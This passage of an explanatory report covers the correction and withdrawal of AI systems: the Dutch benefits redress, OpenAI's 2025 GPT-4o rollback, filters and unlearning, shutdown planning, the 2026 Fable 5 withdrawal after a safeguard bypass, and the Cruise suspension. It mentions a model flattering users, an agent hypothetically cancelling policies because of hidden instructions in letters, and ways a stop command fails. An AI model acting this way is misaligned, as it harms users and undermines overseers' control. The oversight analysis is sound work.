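The expected total is about €265,000 per recognised parent, more than six times the average award. The rest includes further damages, payments to children and former partners, debts, and the cost of an agency with almost 1,900 full-time staff.

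#### Why it has taken so long

The government could not readily identify the parents it had wronged, so parents had to apply, and staff then went through each file year by year. About a third of the parents recognised as wronged (14,805) had failed a quicker first check. Some parents had moved without leaving an address, and 1,656 families in 45 countries registered for support abroad. A smaller scheme covering housing, health and child benefits required no application because the agency already knew who was entitled.

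Staff apparently also approved compensation for parents who were not entitled to it. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, each of whom received €30,000 or more. That would be nearly half of all recognised parents, at a cost of at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

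NRC's number is an estimate by insiders, so it is less certain than the official counts. If it is even roughly right, nobody knows how many families the tax office harmed. The government had set a minimum award of €30,000, which about 60% of recognised parents received. A flat sum spares victims from proving every loss, but it also makes it expensive to wrongly recognise someone as a victim.

Parents with larger losses can claim further damages. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and the agency had settled 3,300 of their claims. One of the organisations handling the claims completes around 300 a month and would need to complete 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Even if the government meets that target, financial redress will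 end nine years after the scandal became public.

The cost could still grow. The children's scheme pays each child up to €10,000, but on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by one affected parent's children. On 3 December, three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The ruling concerns one family, so it does not settle what other children can claim.

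Parts of the model's origin are also still unclear. In January 2025, members of parliament asked for a final attempt to reconstruct how it came about, according to a letter from DG Toeslagen (2025), the ministry's benefits directorate.

### Correcting the system

Correcting a system can take far less time than compensating its victims. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Dutch tax office said it had deleted its data on second nationalities by mid-2020. Most parents were still waiting for compensation then. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that the privacy regulator later fined the office €2.7 million for keeping and using the data. Deleting nationality doesn't guarantee fair scores, because a model can infer much the same information from a postcode.

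The table compares four ways to correct an AI system.

| Fix | What engineers do | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollback | Put an earlier version back into service | Old faults return, and newer tools may not work with the old version |
| Filter | Block certain inputs or outputs with a separate program | Reworded requests get through, and harmless ones get blocked |
| Retraining | Train the model further, or again, on corrected data | Other abilities get worse, or bad data teaches the same error again |
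| Machine unlearning | Alter the model to remove the influence of particular training data | The model hides the information but still holds it |

#### The ChatGPT rollback of April 2025

Restoring the previous version of a model is usually the quickest fix, if the company has kept it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users found that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. On the night of Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

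On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of what its tests had missed. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process and launched the update. It later suspected that several changes had each seemed helpful alone but had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

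The rollback ended the problem within days, but it couldn't undo anything people had done on the model's bad advice. OpenAI could act quickly partly because it ran the model itself. A company that rents a model from a developer can go back only to versions that the developer still offers. It would also lose every improvement and security fix made since the version it went back to.

#### Filters, retraining and unlearning

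A filter leaves the fault in the model but may prevent it from doing damage. If hidden instructions in letters caused the 40 cancellations, the insurer could block letters that contain suspicious phrases, but an attacker could reword the instructions. A fixed rule that no policy ends without the customer's confirmation would be safer because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack, though it would add a step for every customer who wants to leave.

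Retraining changes the model itself, so it can remove a fault that a filter only covers up. It requires better data than before. If a fraud model is trained on past investigations, and the records still list wrongly accused parents as fraudsters, retraining will make it flag similar parents. Engineers therefore have to correct the old decisions first, which depends on finding the victims. Training can also cause unintended changes in behaviour, as OpenAI's update did.

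Machine unlearning is meant to remove something a model shouldn't have learned, such as private records or instructions for making a weapon. The surest method is to train a new model without that data, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model until it no longer gives the information.

Experiments from 2024 suggest that information often survives unlearning. Jakub Łucki and colleagues took a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge and recovered most of it by training the model on ten unrelated examples. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearned models still held 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and 83% after routine compression that stores the model's numbers less precisely. Newer methods may do better. A company that relies on one should test it by trying to recover the information, because a model may still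 hold information it refuses to give.

Whichever fix the insurer chooses, it should rerun the 40 letters to check whether the fault is gone, and a large set of ordinary letters to look for new faults.

#### The duty to correct under Article 20

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 20 will require a provider with reason to think that its system doesn't comply with the Act to immediately bring it into compliance, disable it, withdraw it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider will also have to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If it learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it will have to immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

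The duty to correct applies only if the system breaks the Act's rules, so an occasional error by a compliant system may not trigger it. Article 20 also doesn't require the provider to revisit the system's past decisions or compensate anyone. Applicants rejected by a faulty hiring tool would still need the employer or a court to reopen their cases.

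## Limiting or withdrawing a system after a failure

The insurer doesn't need a full explanation of the 40 cancellations before it limits the agent. It could switch the agent off, but then nobody would answer that morning's letters. Or it could take away only the agent's ability to cancel policies, which would stop this harm and leave the rest of the service running.

### A ladder of restrictions

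*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes ways for a developer to restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, from blocking individual users to destroying the model. The table lists similar measures from mildest to most severe and applies them to the insurer.

| Step | What the insurer would do | What must exist beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a tool or permission | Block cancellations but let the agent answer letters | A separate permission for each kind of action, enforced outside the model |
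| Cap the rate or scope | Allow ten cancellations an hour, or only for travel policies | Limits that the agent can't change |
| Require approval | Have an employee confirm each cancellation | A queue that holds actions, and staff with time to check them |
| Exclude some users | Stop using the agent for business customers | A reliable way to tell users apart |
| Suspend | Turn the agent off until engineers fix the fault | A tested switch, a person with authority to use it, and a fallback service |
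| Withdraw | Retire the agent for good | A permanent replacement, and a plan for the agent's data and records |

O'Brien and colleagues treat their measures as tools a company can combine. It could, for example, cut off most users but keep access open for emergency services on a list of approved customers. Each company can limit only what it controls, so the insurer can stop its own agent, but only the developer can withdraw the underlying model for everyone.

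The mildest step that reliably stops the harm is usually best, but the insurer may not know at first which step that is. If hidden instructions in a letter caused the cancellations, they might also make the agent send out private files, and blocking cancellations wouldn't prevent that. It would be safer to suspend the agent for an hour, find out what else it could do, and then restore its permissions one at a time.

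### Preparing to stop a system

A company can't restrict a system promptly unless it has decided in advance what should trigger a restriction and who may order it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that the company needs continuous logging and monitoring to know when the system has crossed a threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model starts giving unrelated answers at 1 a.m. When users mark more than 3% of answers unsatisfactory, the service automatically shuts down for everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team suspects a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the response plan and shuts the model down completely. They also cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it.

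Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety plans name an executive who may authorise a model's internal use before an audit is complete, but nobody who may pause or restrict it. Companies may have given someone this authority privately. But OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 partly because nobody with the authority to stop them had put the warnings together.

#### Slowing a system that outruns its overseers

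An agent can do a lot of damage before even a well-prepared person steps in:

actions before anyone can intervene = actions per hour × delay in hours

If the insurer's monitoring takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm and the agent cancels 80 policies an hour, the agent will cancel 40 before anyone can stop it. Carlucci and colleagues require the company to notice when a system acts faster than its overseers can detect and stop a problem. The company must then slow the system or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up.

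A cap of ten cancellations an hour would have reduced the damage to five policies. It would barely inconvenience the insurer if customers rarely cancel. The same approach would make a coding agent much less useful, because speed is a large part of why people use one.

#### A switch that works and a service to fall back on

Stop commands can fail. Carlucci and colleagues list several ways:

- Programs that the agent started keep running after the agent stops.
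- The agent holds a saved credential that still works after staff revoke its permission.
- The shutdown procedure waits for the agent to cooperate.
- The command interrupts a job halfway, for instance after the agent has deleted an old record and before it has written the new one.

An AI model helped to generate this list, so the items are hypothetical, but engineers can test for each one in a drill. Carlucci and colleagues also require companies not to deploy a system in any way that would prevent a safe shutdown. The insurer would break this rule if its claims staff could no longer open customers' files without the agent.

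O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back on an earlier version of the model, ordinary software or human operators. A human fallback works only if the company still employs enough people who can do the job. O'Brien and colleagues also want contracts to allow restrictions and to make exceptions to any guaranteed level of service. Otherwise, a developer might put a dangerous model back into use to avoid paying penalties.

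### What makes restriction slow or harmful

#### Dependence and commercial pressure

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because it was posting offensive messages. Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They expect companies to hesitate more to withdraw a model that is part of many services, and warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths.

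Italy provides some evidence of what happens when people suddenly lose an AI service. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access on 28 April after giving users more information and control over their data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. In the short term, experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones produced more and better code. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so these results are probably a poor guide to what would happen at firms that now run much of their work through AI.

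A developer that restricts its model also loses revenue, and its customers may move to a competitor. If the competitor's model has the same fault, the restriction has cost the developer money without making anyone safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool such losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Such a club would need rules to stop careless members from relying on everyone else's money.

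#### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can restrict only the copies of a model that it controls. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open-source models from their proposal, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines, change it and pass it on. Taking down the download page doesn't affect copies people already have, and users can remove any filter that came with the model.

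Developers can also lose control of a model's weights through accident or theft. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly, and copies kept spreading despite Meta's requests to remove them.

Cloud companies could refuse to run a model that authorities consider dangerous. This would hinder people who needed thousands of chips, but not people with suitable hardware of their own. A developer considering an open release therefore has to treat any danger it has missed as permanent, and needs stronger evidence before release than a developer that can still switch its model off.

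The same permanence makes open-weight models useful as a fallback, because no company or government can cut off a copy that a customer already runs. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model in July 2026 when commercial models refused to help it investigate the break-in.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government took two Anthropic AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market for most of June 2026. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

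On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from the Commerce Department, an order notifying a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The order covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

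Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The government had ordered the company to exclude only some users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to control access by nationality.

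#### Why the government acted

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this information from attackers.

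The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, so its side is harder to assess. According to 9to5Mac, an official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, but Anthropic's account concerns Fable 5. The government may also have had evidence that it did not share.

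On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some new models and prompt notice of serious ways around their safeguards.

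#### What happened to customers

There seems to be no overall measure of how the withdrawal affected customers, but some described its effects. The workspace app Notion switched customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). A writer at ServeTheHome, a technology site, had to stop a development project because the older models were much less accurate at it.

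*Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* (Kondratiuk, 2026) describes running an important workflow on a backup model the next day. The prompts needed restructuring, and the backup expected a different format for tool calls. Discussion of the post focused on a step that silently did nothing, which is worse than an obvious crash because people may assume the work is done. The consultancy Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to other models, and to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or different behaviour.

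The withdrawal alarmed European companies in particular. Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, said almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). He sees no ready alternative to American models and advises companies to reduce their most critical dependencies first.

Yet this was a fairly mild test of dependence, because the two models had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Birchall's figure of more than 300,000 business customers covers all of Anthropic, so it doesn't show how many relied on Fable 5. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year, or every model from one developer, would do much more damage.

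### California's suspension of Cruise

Car regulators have restricted AI systems in smaller steps. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, immediately and with no end date, but let the company keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver.

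The department's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. It said Cruise had at first not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this account. The department also told Cruise what it would have to do to get the permits back.

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. But it never restarted its driverless taxi service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension contributed to this, along with high costs and the loss of trust.

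California could act against Cruise within weeks because the company needed permits to operate, and officials could suspend one permit while leaving another in place. Anthropic needed no such permit to release Fable 5. The Commerce Department instead used export law, which restricts who may receive a product and is poorly suited to removing one dangerous ability from it.

### What EU authorities can do

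The EU AI Act gives national authorities and the European Commission separate powers to restrict AI.

| | Article 79 | Article 93 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts | National market surveillance authorities | The European Commission |
| What it covers | AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots |
| When they can act | The authority has evaluated the system and found that it breaks the Act's rules | The Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate |
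| What they can demand | Correction, withdrawal or recall, within 15 working days at most | Compliance, measures against a serious systemic risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall |

If a company doesn't take adequate action under Article 79, the national authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the rules but is still dangerous, it can act under Article 82.

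Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. It can hold talks with the provider before requesting anything, and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

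The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. By early December, neither these powers nor Article 79 appeared to have led to a public order to restrict or recall an AI product. Article 79 has limited use until the high-risk rules apply, since authorities can so far enforce little more than the Act's bans and some transparency rules. Nobody can yet tell how quickly either procedure would work in an emergency. A recall of an open-weight model could stop the provider from distributing new copies but could not retrieve existing ones.

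### Preventing arbitrary use

A government that can withdraw an AI model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. President Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", and Birchall suggests that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic itself. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers.

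Unpredictable orders may also discourage research. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that this style of regulation has a "chilling effect", since companies may hesitate to release a model if they could lose billions in revenue. Anthropic warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also listed lost revenue and disruption among the possible results of government action, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A prospectus is weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are, because companies include every risk that investors might later sue over.

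The evidence that the June order was political is also weak. The government lifted the order within three weeks, after Anthropic changed its safeguards. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests it was worried about powerful models in general. But because the order was secret, Anthropic's customers could not judge whether it was justified.

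Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process could require officials to choose the mildest step that would work and to explain why anything milder would fail. Under such a rule, officials might have had to consider a temporary block on cybersecurity requests in June, which would have left Fable 5 available for other work.

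Officials would also need a standard for how serious a problem must be to justify limiting or withdrawing a system. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for techniques that bypass safeguards. It scores a technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. Developers have an interest in a lenient standard, so a regulator should set the thresholds.

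In an emergency, officials may have to order a system limited or withdrawn before anyone can review the decision. The law could make such an order expire after two weeks unless an independent body confirms it. If publishing the evidence would help attackers, the reviewers could examine it in confidence. The order should also state what the company must do to bring the system back, as California's order did for Cruise. The system can return gradually, starting with a small group of users, as happened with Mythos 5, so that fewer people are exposed if the fix fails.
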